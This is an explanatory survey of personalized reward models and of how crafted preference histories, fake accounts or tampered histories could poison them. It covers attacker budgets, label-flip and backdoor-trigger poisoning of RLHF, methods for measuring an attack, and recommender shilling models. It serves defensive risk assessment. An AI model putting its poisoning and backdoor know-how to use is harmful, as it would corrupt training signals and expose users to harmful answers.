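# Manipulating Personalized Reward Models with Crafted Preference Histories

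## How a reward model learns one user's preferences

A reward model is a program that gives an AI system's answer a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. Most reward models are themselves language models whose last layer is changed to output a single number instead of the next word. Developers use the score to train or steer the language model that writes the answers, called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2025) calls it a critical component of the language models that companies run in production. A personalized reward model scores the same answer differently for different users, based on their past preferences.

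That dependence on the past makes the model useful, but also open to manipulation. Whoever controls an account controls its preference history, which is all the feedback the system has stored for it, and could fill that history with invented preferences. A crafted history is one written to change what the system does rather than to report what someone likes. The worry is that it could lead the model to score a harmful answer above a safe one. How realistic that is depends first on how the model calculates a score from a handful of choices.

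### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is the comparison: a record that a user preferred one answer to another for the same prompt. A comparison contains no number. To get from choices to numbers, nearly everyone in this field uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has reward $r_A$ and answer B has reward $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

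$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% for an answer whose reward is higher by 1, 88% for a lead of 2, and about 99% for a lead of 4.6. The formula allows for inconsistent choices, which people do make. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and favored the same answer in only 51 of 75 cases.

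Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write this as minimizing a sum over all comparisons, in which each one contributes

$$\log\bigl(1+\exp(-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}))\bigr)$$

The slope of that expression shows how strongly a single comparison affects the model. The effect is proportional to one minus the probability that the model already gives to the recorded choice, so a choice that the model rated at 50% has fifty times the effect of one that it rated at 99%. Surprising comparisons therefore change the model most, whether they are honest or invented.

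The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that rewards learned this way can have very different scales for different users. The number to watch for safety is therefore the margin, which is the reward of a safe answer minus the reward of a harmful answer to the same prompt.

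### How the score reaches the policy

A score has no effect until something acts on it. In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, gives the resulting policy for user $i$ in closed form:

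$$\pi_i(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp(\eta\, r_i(x,y))$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\eta$ a number that sets how strongly reward counts. The odds of the safe answer against the harmful one are therefore the starting model's odds multiplied by $\exp(\eta \times \text{margin})$. Suppose the starting model writes the safe answer a thousand times as often as the harmful one, $\eta$ is 1, and someone has pushed the margin down to −2. The odds are still about 135 to 1 for the safe answer. A harmful answer can have the higher reward and still be rare, so a result about the reward model alone doesn't show that harmful answers will be common.

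Choosing the best of $n$ candidates requires no training of the policy. The policy writes $n$ answers, and the user sees the one with the highest reward. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) used up to 40 candidates, and the advantage of its personalized model over an ordinary one grew with $n$. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) reports that picking from 30 candidates with a trained per-user reward model raised word overlap with a reference text by 15.5% over a random pick. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses up to 64 candidates. This method can select a harmful answer only if the policy writes one. If each candidate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful, a batch of 40 contains at least one harmful answer about 4% of the time.

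The third method is guided decoding, in which the reward shifts the probabilities of the next words as the policy writes the answer. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) argues that only this method scales to many users, because separate reinforcement learning for each user takes too much computation and best-of-$n$ makes people wait. A recent example is *PrefReward* (2026), which steers the wording with a matrix of the user's preferences. Guided decoding can also lead a policy to text it would almost never produce unaided, so the reassuring 4% figure does not apply here. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists sensitivity to adversarial inputs among the weaknesses of guided decoding.

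### A shared part and a user part

An ordinary reward model averages over everyone's preferences. Barreto and colleagues point out that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model that always picks the majority's favourite leaves 49% of people dissatisfied every time. Individual users supply too little data to train a separate reward model for each person. In the benchmark that Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built for *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, the median user from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, supplied only seven comparisons.

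Designers therefore split the model into a shared part, whose parameters are learned from all accounts and used for all of them, and a much smaller user part, which the system infers from one account's history. Barreto and colleagues distinguish *training*, which sets the shared part from a large pool of raters, from *adaptation*, which sets the user part for a newcomer while the shared part stays frozen. This distinction is probably the most useful fact about these designs for a defender, because a history changes only its own account's scores unless the developer also collects it for training, in which case it can change everyone's.

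The mathematics comes from collaborative ranking, a branch of recommender-system research. Draw up a table $P$ with one row for each of $N$ users and one column for each of $M$ items, and let each cell hold the reward of that item for that user. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies within each row. Since a user compares only a few pairs, the data say almost nothing about most cells, and the table is beyond recovery unless the rows resemble one another. The assumption that rescues it is that every row is a weighted mixture of the same $B$ rows, with $B$ far smaller than $N$ or $M$:

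$$p_i = w_{i1}R_1 + w_{i2}R_2 + \dots + w_{iB}R_B$$

Stacking these equations for all users gives $P = WR$, where $W$ holds the users' weights and $R$ the common rows. With 1,000 users, 10,000 items and $B=5$, this reduces the number of unknowns from ten million to 55,000. Only five of these are specific to each user, and a few comparisons can partly determine them.

The table $R$ cannot be used for language, because an "item" is now a prompt together with an answer, and no table can have a column for every such pair. Even for a small model from a few years ago, the number of possible word sequences has more than 9,000 digits. Bose and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Washington, therefore replace $R$ with a function $R_\phi(x,y)$ that takes a prompt and an answer and returns $B$ numbers, called basis rewards. User $i$'s personal score is the weighted sum $w_i \cdot R_\phi(x,y)$.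 In their experiments, the function is a linear layer on top of an existing reward model.

LoRe first learns the basis rewards and the weights of the training users together. When a new user arrives, the basis rewards stay fixed and only the weights move:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_j \log\bigl(1+\exp(-w\cdot d_j)\bigr)$$

where $d_j$ is the list of differences between the chosen and the rejected answer, one entry per basis reward, in the user's $j$-th comparison. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one.

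A toy case shows how little data this takes. Suppose there are two basis rewards, one favouring brevity and one favouring detail. In the new user's first comparison, the chosen answer leads by 2 on brevity and trails by 1 on detail, so $d_1=(2,-1)$. The best fit puts all the weight on brevity, because no other comparison favours detail. In the second comparison, the chosen answer trails by 1 on brevity and leads by 1 on detail, and the best fit becomes roughly 0.54 for brevity and 0.46 for detail. The basis rewards have not changed, but these two comparisons determine the user's scores for every answer to every prompt, including prompts on subjects the user never raised.

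The method works to a degree on real people. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, LoRe correctly predicted 71% of new users' choices, using an average of fewer than four comparisons from each user. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicted 61%. The gap was much smaller on summaries of Reddit posts, at about 67% against 64% with the larger training set.

### Other forms of the user part

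Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind independently developed the same architecture, which they call reward features. The reward is a weighted sum of features, $r_h(x,y)=\langle \phi(x,y), w_h\rangle$, with weights $w_h$ for person $h$. Unlike LoRe's, these weights can be negative, so the model can represent a user who dislikes a feature. It adapts to a new user by logistic regression, and about 30 comparisons were enough for it to do well on 500 simulated users held out of training. With ten comparisons, it predicted around 70% of choices correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten in their prompts, did no better than chance.

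In variational preference learning (VPL), introduced by Poddar and colleagues, an encoder network reads a new user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a vector $z$, without any fitting for that user. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input, giving $r(s,z)$, where $s$ is the item being judged. The training objective has one term that rewards correct predictions and another that keeps the distribution over $z$ close to a standard one. The policy can also take $z$ as an input, so there is no need to train a separate policy for each user.

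*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents each user by an ideal point in a space of answers, and the closer an answer is to that point, the better it is for that user. The ideal point is a mixture of $K$ prototypes shared by all users, $a_i=\sum_k w_{ik}\,p_k$, again with non-negative weights that sum to one. For a new user, the system fits only those weights.

Meta reward modeling (MRM), the method in *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), keeps the weighted sum of basis rewards but learns starting weights $w_0$ from which a few small corrections, $w \leftarrow w-\alpha\nabla L(w)$, bring the model close to a new user's preferences. Here $L$ is the same Bradley-Terry loss on that user's comparisons, and $\alpha$ is the step size. During training, MRM tests the corrected weights on held-out comparisons, then adjusts both $w_0$ and the basis rewards.

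SynthesizeMe represents the user with text instead of a vector. A language model guesses why the user made each choice, keeps the explanations that help it predict the same user's other choices, and condenses them into a written persona. The persona and a few informative examples from the history then go into the prompt of a language model that acts as judge. With Llama 3.1 8B as judge, accuracy on Chatbot Arena users rose from about 54% to 62%. A defender can read a persona, which isn't possible with $z$. But such judges are not reliable everywhere. For example, a similar one in *Test-Time Personalization*, built on a smaller model, scored 49.9% on pairs of candidate texts.

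Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, also use text, and then add something that matters more for security. Their model, from Alibaba's Qwen-Character team, writes a persona and a weighted scoring rubric to suit the question at hand. It does so several times and averages the scores. It then finds the nearest of 50 user prototypes, picks the most similar users there, scores the same answer by *their* preferences, and adds that average:

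$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j^{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k^{\text{similar}}$$

With eight of the user's own scores and four from similar users, accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 72.7% to 74.3%. The formula weights the user's average and the similar users' average equally, so each of the four similar users carries an eighth of the total weight. Other people's histories therefore affect a user's score while the system is running, without retraining the shared part. Stated-preference data also treats safety as a matter of taste. In a PRISM sample printed by Zhang and colleagues, one user gives fluency a 98 and safety a 29.

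How much the user-specific part of a reward model contributes is disputed. Kang calls the evidence mixed, and the comparison in *P-GenRM* supports this. On Chatbot Arena users, an ordinary fine-tuned reward model reached 67%, while the personalized models VPL and PAL, built on the same 8B model, stayed below 59%. Good results for a design on one dataset are weak evidence that it will do well on another.

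In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models that read the user's past comparisons as part of the prompt. They swapped the labels in this history, so that every chosen answer became the rejected one. The swapped history describes a user with opposite tastes, yet about 86% of the predictions that had been correct did not change. The models did use the history, since their training accuracy on one dataset fell from 97% to 48% without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. If so, the content of a crafted history could affect such models' predictions more than its labels do.

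The paper's own method, preference-aligned test-time training, depends on which answer the user labels as better. Each comparison adds $\eta\, v\,(k^+-k^-)^\top$ to a weight matrix for that user, where $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and the rejected answer and $v$ points in the direction of higher reward. The paper proves that, for a single network block, reversing every label exactly reverses the change in the margin. In the experiments, reversing the labels changed 78% of predictions, and the method was more accurate than every alternative tested, including MRM. A model that follows true preferences more faithfully will presumably follow false ones more faithfully too, but none of the papers in this group tested that.

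### How far the likeness to recommender systems goes

LoRe takes its factorization from recommender research, and Zhang and colleagues name collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's ratings from other people's, as their inspiration. Recommender systems and personalized reward models both serve many users, have little data on each, and fill the gaps with what they have learned from others.

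A reward model can use other users' data to learn one user's preferences only if those other users are numerous and varied. Barreto and colleagues prove an error bound that does not shrink to zero when the number of raters is fixed, however many comparisons each supplies. For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when the developer draws a new rater for every comparison. Kang shows that the users' weights must together cover every direction in which a change in reward could alter the best answer. The statistical ideal is therefore many varied accounts with short histories, which is close to the worst case for anyone who has to decide which accounts are genuine.

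Unlike a film recommender, a reward model has no fixed catalogue. The recommender's table has a column for every film, so a false profile can target a film by rating it. A reward model computes the basis rewards from an answer's text, and can do so even for an answer nobody has seen. Two consequences follow from the formulas, though these are inferences, not measurements. First, an attacker cannot promote one harmful answer by voting for it repeatedly, because the policy may never produce those words again. The votes can only work through generalization. Second, for the same reason, their effect spreads to other subjects. A change in one user's weights alters that user's scores on every subject, and a change in the basis rewards does this for all users at once.

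Chatbot users also help create the options that the system compares. In both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, participants started the conversations, which influenced what was compared, whereas a film recommender's users can only choose among existing films.

### What is in use

As of late 2026, personalized reward models are mainly a research subject. Wang and colleagues wrote in September that most RLHF pipelines still learn one shared reward model. Much of the evidence above comes from simulated users or from small models, including Wang and colleagues' models, which had between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. LoRe, reward features and P-GenRM came from Meta, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, so large developers are interested, but their papers don't show that they use these methods in products.

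The visible personalization in deployed assistants works through memory. The system stores notes about a user and puts the relevant ones into the prompt. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* connects this approach to personalized reward models. It had 87 people judge answers to their own ChatGPT queries, with and without their own memories, and trained a reward model $R(q,y,M)$ whose score depends on the query, the answer and the stored memories. That model, also a research prototype, predicted 73% of clear preferences.

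Outsiders cannot tell whether any live service conditions its reward model on the individual account. Companies generally do not disclose whether they keep feedback grouped by account when they train the shared reward model, how much weight one account can have in that training, or how soon new feedback takes effect.

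## Stating the attack and measuring its success

Companies disclose little about how they use feedback, so anyone assessing this risk has to start from assumptions. The same crafted history can be harmless in one system and serious in another, depending on who wrote it, who receives the resulting answers and whether the reward model's score affects those answers. It is best to write these assumptions down before testing, because afterwards it is easy to pick whichever measure looks best.

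### Who writes the data, and who suffers

In an own-account attack, a user fills their own history with false preferences, and only that user's scores change. In a fake-account attack, one person runs many accounts and the developer trains on the comparisons from them, which changes the shared part of the reward model and so alters the answers other users receive. With P-GenRM, fake accounts can affect other users without any retraining. In an altered-history attack, an outsider changes another person's history, and that person then gets harmful answers they didn't ask for.

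*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In conference slides, Vassilev distinguishes misuse, where someone deliberately gets around the owner's restrictions on a generative system, from integrity violations, where an attacker makes a model produce incorrect output. An own-account attack is misuse, and the other two are integrity violations.

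Own-account attacks raise an awkward question, because the user can already type anything into the prompt. What does a crafted history add? One way to put a number on it is

$$\text{gain} = \max_{x} P(\text{harmful}\mid x, h) - \max_{x} P(\text{harmful}\mid x, \varnothing)$$

where $h$ is the crafted history, $\varnothing$ is an empty one, and the maximum runs over the prompts $x$ that the attacker could find with a fixed amount of effort. If the best prompt gets 20 harmful answers in 1,000 attempts with or without the history, the gain is zero, however far the margin has moved. The gain is also zero if the policy never writes the harmful answer and the system only chooses among the policy's candidates, or if a separate filter removes the answer whatever its score.

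*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) counts it as a benefit of personalization that people no longer have to engineer their prompts repeatedly, because the system automatically applies what it has learned. A crafted preference history would give an attacker the same convenience, but that matters little to someone who wants a single answer. The history probably matters more when the developer screens prompts but not histories, because the push towards a harmful answer then comes from input that isn't screened. This is an inference from how such screens work, and an assessor can test it by leaving the filters on.

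Altered-history attacks have a counterpart in recommender research called profile pollution, in which the attacker tampers with the histories of genuine users. Profile pollution is difficult. In the experiments of *Potent but Stealthy* (2025), a leading earlier attack put the target item in the top ten only about 1% of the time on the Beauty dataset. The paper's own attack did better, but it weakened when the altered histories had to resemble normal ones. Attackers can tamper with preference data in similar ways. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) mention malware on someone's device that submits false comparisons in that person's name. If the developer also trains on those comparisons, the harm spreads beyond that person.

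### What the attacker controls, knows and can afford

Published attacks differ most in how much of a comparison the attacker writes. Wu and colleagues let their attacker only flip the labels on existing comparisons. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the attacker is a hired annotator who writes prompts and picks between two answers from a model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an ordinary chatbot user, who chooses the prompt and the vote while the model writes every answer. The attacker in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) writes the most, generating new preference data as a complete dataset or an addition to an existing one.

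In the fitting formula of a design like LoRe, a comparison affects the user's weights only through $d_j$, its list of reward differences. An attacker who controls only the labels can reverse the sign of each $d_j$, so ten pairs allow at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$ histories. Choosing the prompts changes which pairs appear, and an attacker who also writes the answers can produce almost any $d_j$ that the basis rewards can represent. Test results for an attacker who writes the text therefore overstate what a normal chatbot user could do.

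Flipping existing labels and adding new comparisons are also different capabilities. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who injects new data may need a large amount of it, and contrasts this with efficient attacks that flip a small, carefully chosen subset of labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies the flipping attacker, who cannot generate new pairs. Flipping other people's labels requires access to their records, which fake accounts don't provide, so the small numbers from flipping experiments are not estimates of how much data a fake-account attack needs.

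The assessor should also state what the attacker knows. Wu and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the model's architecture and the whole dataset from attackers who know neither, or only part of the data. For a personalized reward model, the assessor should add whether the attacker knows how the system fits the user-specific part of the model, and whether they can see scores or only answers. Secrecy may protect less than developers hope. In simulated robot control, attacks designed without knowledge of the architecture worked about as well as those designed with it. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied rankings in which people vote between two anonymous chatbots, and could identify open-weight models from their answers with over 80% precision.

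A statement of the attack should give the attacker's budget both as a count and as a share of the data. In one of Hillel and colleagues' experiments, 100 false examples among 10,000 honest ones were enough for the model to choose a false financial headline in 73% of two-option questions, up from 34%. They concluded that the number of false examples mattered more than their proportion. Percentages in other papers are easier to judge when converted to counts. Rando and Tramèr needed about 5% of their data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons, to change the policy. If every account supplied seven comparisons, the median in the Chatbot Arena data, the attacker would need about 300 accounts. Each account takes money or effort to create and keep, so the number of accounts largely determines how much of these the attack requires. Using fewer accounts with longer histories would take less money or effort,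 but would be easier to notice.

### Margins, flips and harmful answers

Take $K$ pairs, each with a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt. Let $m_k$ be the margin on pair $k$ under a comparison history and $m_k'$ the margin under the crafted one. The mean change in margin is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(m_k'-m_k)$$

and the flip rate is the share of pairs with $m_k>0$ for which $m_k'<0$. Pairs that were already the wrong way round can't flip, so they don't belong in the denominator. There may be plenty of them. The reward model that Rando and Tramèr trained on clean data put the safe answer first in only 73% of test pairs.

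Two attacks can have the same mean change in margin but different flip rates. Suppose five pairs have margins of 0.5, 0.5, 3, 3 and 3. An attack that lowers every margin by 1 has a mean change of −1 and flips two pairs. An attack that lowers only one of the large margins, by 5, has the same mean change but flips one pair. The mean change also depends on the scale of a user's rewards, which can differ widely between users. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance as the variance of the reward over answers that the policy itself would write to a prompt. The square root of twice that variance is the typical difference in reward between two such answers. Dividing the change in margin by this typical difference gives a number that can be compared across users.

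Neither metric measures how often the policy gives harmful answers. These can stay rare after a flip, as the closed formula for a trained policy showed, but they can also become much more common without one. Suppose $\eta=1$, the starting model favours the safe answer by only 10 to 1, and the attack reduces the margin from 6 to 1. The margin is still positive, so there is no flip, but the share of harmful answers rises from about 0.02% to 3.5%.

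An attack's effect also depends on how the system uses the score. If the system picks the best of $n$ candidates, only their order matters, so reversing two candidates by a small margin has the same effect as reversing them by a large one. In reinforcement learning, the size of the score differences matters too. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the reward to the power of −1/3. Training can therefore be slow even with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly, if its scores lie close together, and presumably the same holds for one that ranks harmful answers first. They also prove that the same reward model can give well-separated scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. An assessor who tests with a substitute for the deployed policy may therefore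 overestimate or underestimate the attack's effect.

### Why the policy itself needs testing

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, by Fady Rezk and colleagues, provides the best evidence that reward scores are a poor guide to personalized behaviour. They compared six personalization methods, including LoRe, PAL and VPL, with ordinary reward models. For each method they measured reward accuracy, the share of a new user's held-out comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly. They also measured policy accuracy, which is how often the preferred answer ranks higher when the reward is combined with the policy's own word probabilities, as guided decoding does.

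On summaries of Reddit posts, the rankings of methods by reward accuracy and by policy accuracy barely agreed. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.08 and 0.31 depending on the size of the policy, so the method with higher reward accuracy in a pair also had higher policy accuracy only about 54% to 66% of the time. LoRe did well on both, with 83% reward accuracy and 81% policy accuracy. A simpler method that gives each user a small network reached 77% reward accuracy but only 50% to 55% policy accuracy, below the 62% to 65% of the policy with no reward model. On PRISM, $\tau$ was between 0.17 and 0.29.

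Ranking two existing texts is still not the same as writing one, so Rezk and colleagues built a third dataset, Pref-LaMP, from researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave them. The reward model has to prefer the author's real title to that of a similar paper. The policy then writes a title of its own, and the score is its word overlap with the real one. These are the results with a policy of 7 billion parameters:

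| Method | Reward accuracy (%) | Word overlap with the real title | Cases where the reward model rated its own guided title above the unguided one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 85.0 | 45.96 | 99.9 |
| GenARM (ordinary, built for guided decoding) | 83.9 | 45.17 | 99.8 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 45.97 | 73.7 |
| PReF (personalized) | 51.5 | 45.82 | 55.5 |
| No reward model | – | 45.46 | – |
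| Similar past examples in the prompt | – | 48.90 | – |

PReF's accuracy was close to chance, and LoRe was almost 20 points less accurate than the ordinary model, but the titles were equally good. In the last column, GenARM scored its guided titles above the unguided ones nearly every time, although the guided titles overlapped slightly less with those the authors had written. An assessor should therefore never use the reward model under attack to decide whether the answers became more harmful.

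The study did not test an attack, its policies were small, and it measured title overlap, which is very different from harm. The main PRISM figures use one test comparison for each of 139 users, so an accuracy of 65% has an error of about 8 points either way, and some of the weak correlation must be noise. On the full test data, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 78% to 65%. The correlations also compare different methods; within one fixed system, a lower margin should still mean more harmful answers. Still, the study shows that a change in reward can't be used in place of a measured change in behaviour.

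A newer benchmark hasn't shown that a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the answers it helps produce. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranks six ordinary reward models by accuracy, then by the quality of the answers obtained when they guide best-of-16 selection and reinforcement learning. The correlations between the accuracy and answer-quality rankings were 0.26 and 0.37 on the new benchmark, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 on two older personalized benchmarks. Ma, Gao and colleagues call this faithful prediction, which seems too generous, because randomly shuffling the six models would give a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

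Poisoning experiments show the same gap, but its size varies a lot. Rando and Tramèr taught a reward model to favour harmful answers whenever a secret word appeared in the prompt. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with that word from 75% to 44%, but corrupting the policy took around ten times as much poison. Wu and colleagues found a much smaller gap. Flipping 0.3% of the labels in a safety dataset made a target answer outscore the alternatives nearly every time, and flipping 1% made the trained policy give that answer 93% of the time, up from less than 1%. They ran the language-model experiment only once, and suspect that the dataset was unusually easy to poison because it repeats many prompts and answers.

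Hillel and colleagues trained a model directly on votes, without a separate reward model, and asked it about an invented animal. The model chose a false statement over a true one 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5%. After the same amount of training, it still answered open questions with what it had learned earlier. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were false, only 16% of its open answers were false. For insecure computer code, the rate was higher in open-ended tasks (60%) than in the two-option test (53%). A two-option test can therefore overstate or understate an attack's success.

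None of these attacks targeted a personalized reward model. The closest case with user-specific scores is a recommendation study with no attacker. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026), a fixed scoring model ranked 3,407 different products first across users, but the policy trained on those scores concentrated on a narrow set of products. Personal information in the reward may therefore never reach the policy, and in such a system a crafted history's effect on the user-specific part of the reward could also be lost.

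The choice of prompts for the policy test depends on the type of attack. *AlignPoison* (2026), which covers attacks on generative recommenders, scores each poisoned context by multiplying the attack's success rate in that context by how often the context occurs naturally. This suits fake-account and altered-history attacks, because their victims ask ordinary questions. If an attack works 40% of the time on a subject that makes up one in 10,000 prompts, it affects four answers in 100,000. In an own-account attack, the attacker picks the question, so the right figure is the success rate on the prompt where the attack works best, not the average.

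### Controls and the number of trials

A test of a crafted history should include two controls. The first is no history, which shows what the shared part of the model does for a newcomer. The second is an honest history of the same length, because any history moves the user's weights. Length matters because real histories are short. In the data that Rezk and colleagues used, new users had an average of 14.5 comparisons in PRISM and 49 in Pref-LaMP. If the crafted history has 500 comparisons, the honest one should have 500 too.

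The third control is an honest user with unusual tastes, such as a crime novelist who likes blunt descriptions of violence. If this user's margins fall as far as the attacker's, the weakness is in how much influence the design gives any user's preferences, and a detector that caught the attacker would probably flag the novelist too. A history with random labels is a useful additional control. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* includes a similar check, in which training on random rewards left the variety of top recommendations almost unchanged, so training alone did not explain the collapse in variety.

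Suppose harmful answers make up 0.5% of the total with no history, 0.9% with an honest one and 1.2% with a crafted one. The false preferences then account for only 0.3 points of the 0.7-point rise. To have an 80% chance of telling 0.9% from 1.2% at the usual 5% significance level, an assessor needs about 18,000 answers for each history. Ma and colleagues' benchmark has roughly 1,000 pairs per subject, which gives an error of about 3 points either way. That is acceptable when measuring an accuracy of 70%, but too large for detecting a difference of 0.3 points.

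Finding no harmful answers at all is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

so a perfect record in 300 trials is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 1%. On a service that answers a million such prompts, that would be 10,000 harmful answers. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

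That calculation assumes the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are 30 answers from each of ten crafted histories, they count as only ten trials for estimating how many histories work, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. An automated judge also makes errors. If 0.1% of answers are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, about ten of every eleven flagged answers are mistakes, so a person should check each flagged answer.

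### Attackers who adapt

All of this arithmetic applies only if the trials resemble what the attacker will do. Testing random histories measures how well they work on average, but an attacker will submit the best one they can find. Suppose one crafted history in 1,000 works. A test of 300 random ones will find none that work 74% of the time. An attacker who can privately try 3,000 on a similar model has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works on that model, and needs to submit only that one.

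How an attacker plans the manipulation can matter as much as the total amount. *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (2025) studies rankings that learn from clicks. In that paper, a simple attack that started early and then stopped did no lasting damage, but a better-planned attack with the same total amount of manipulation succeeded. The paper also says it is unfair to compare either attack with those by attackers who watch users' feedback and adjust, because they have far more information. A report of a failed attack should therefore include what the attacker could see.

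More computation doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Fleisig and colleagues tested an attacker who recalculated the chatbot ranking before every vote to find the most useful choice, and another who followed a fixed rule. With up to 10,000 votes each, the recalculating attacker moved chatbots up by as many as 20 places and the fixed-rule attacker by at most 15. But the fixed-rule attacker got 15 chatbots into the top five, while the recalculating attacker got eight. Wu and colleagues found that the best attack varied from task to task, and they criticize earlier work for typically testing only one.

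In a fair test, evaluators give the attacker a description of the defence, several methods to try and the chance to revise after each failure, and they record the number of attempts. They then measure the best history again on new prompts before reporting it, because the best of several thousand attempts may have scored well by chance.

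## What fake profiles did to recommender systems

Most empirical evidence about false preference data comes from recommender systems. For more than twenty years, researchers have tested fake-profile injection, or shilling, by creating fake users with invented ratings and measuring how the recommendations change for everyone else. In the terms used above, this is a fake-account attack.

Almost all of these experiments ran on copies of old datasets, so they show what such attacks can do but not how common they are. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, looked for signs of shilling for new films on MovieLens, the film site their research group runs, and found none. But Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, cite experiments in which attacks succeeded against YouTube, Amazon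 and Yelp.

### The parts of a fake profile

Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, divides a fake profile into four parts. The target item is the product that the attacker wants the system to recommend more often (a push attack) or less often (a nuke attack). The selected items are products that the attacker picks deliberately, to make the profile resemble those of certain users. The filler items, usually picked at random, make the profile long enough to have influence. Everything else stays unrated, which in a large catalogue means nearly everything. An attack model is a rule for choosing and rating the selected and filler items, and five of them recur throughout the literature:

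| Attack model | Selected items | Filler items | Target item | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random ratings around the average of all ratings | Highest or lowest rating | The overall average |
| Average | None | Random ratings around each item's own average | Highest or lowest rating | The average of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | A few very popular items, all with the highest rating | As in the random attack | Highest rating | Which items are popular, and the overall average |
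| Segment | Items that a chosen group likes, all with the highest rating | Lowest rating | Highest rating | What the group likes |
| Love/hate | None | Highest rating | Lowest rating | Nothing |

### How one fake profile changes a prediction

Williams shows the mechanism with a small table of book ratings. Alice has rated four of six books on a scale from 1 to 5, and the system has to guess what she would give Item6. Eve, who wrote Item6, has added three fake readers who all give it a 5. The system calculates how strongly each reader's ratings correlate with Alice's on the books both have rated, finds the closest match and copies that reader's rating of Item6. These are the six closest readers:

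| Reader | Correlation with Alice | Rating of Item6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack1 | 1.00 | 5 |
| User6 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Attack3 | 0.93 | 5 |
| Attack2 | 0.89 | 5 |
| User2 | 0.76 | 2 |
| User3 | 0.72 | 1 |

Adding the fake readers changes Alice's closest match from User6 to Attack1 and raises the prediction from 2 to 5. Attack1 alone causes this change, because the other two fakes match Alice less closely than User6 does.

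The fake reader Attack1 has a correlation of 1.00 with Alice, but they have rated only two of the same books. With two points, a correlation can only be 1 or −1, unless one of the readers scores both books equally. The 1.00 therefore shows only that Attack1 and Alice agree on which of the two books is better.

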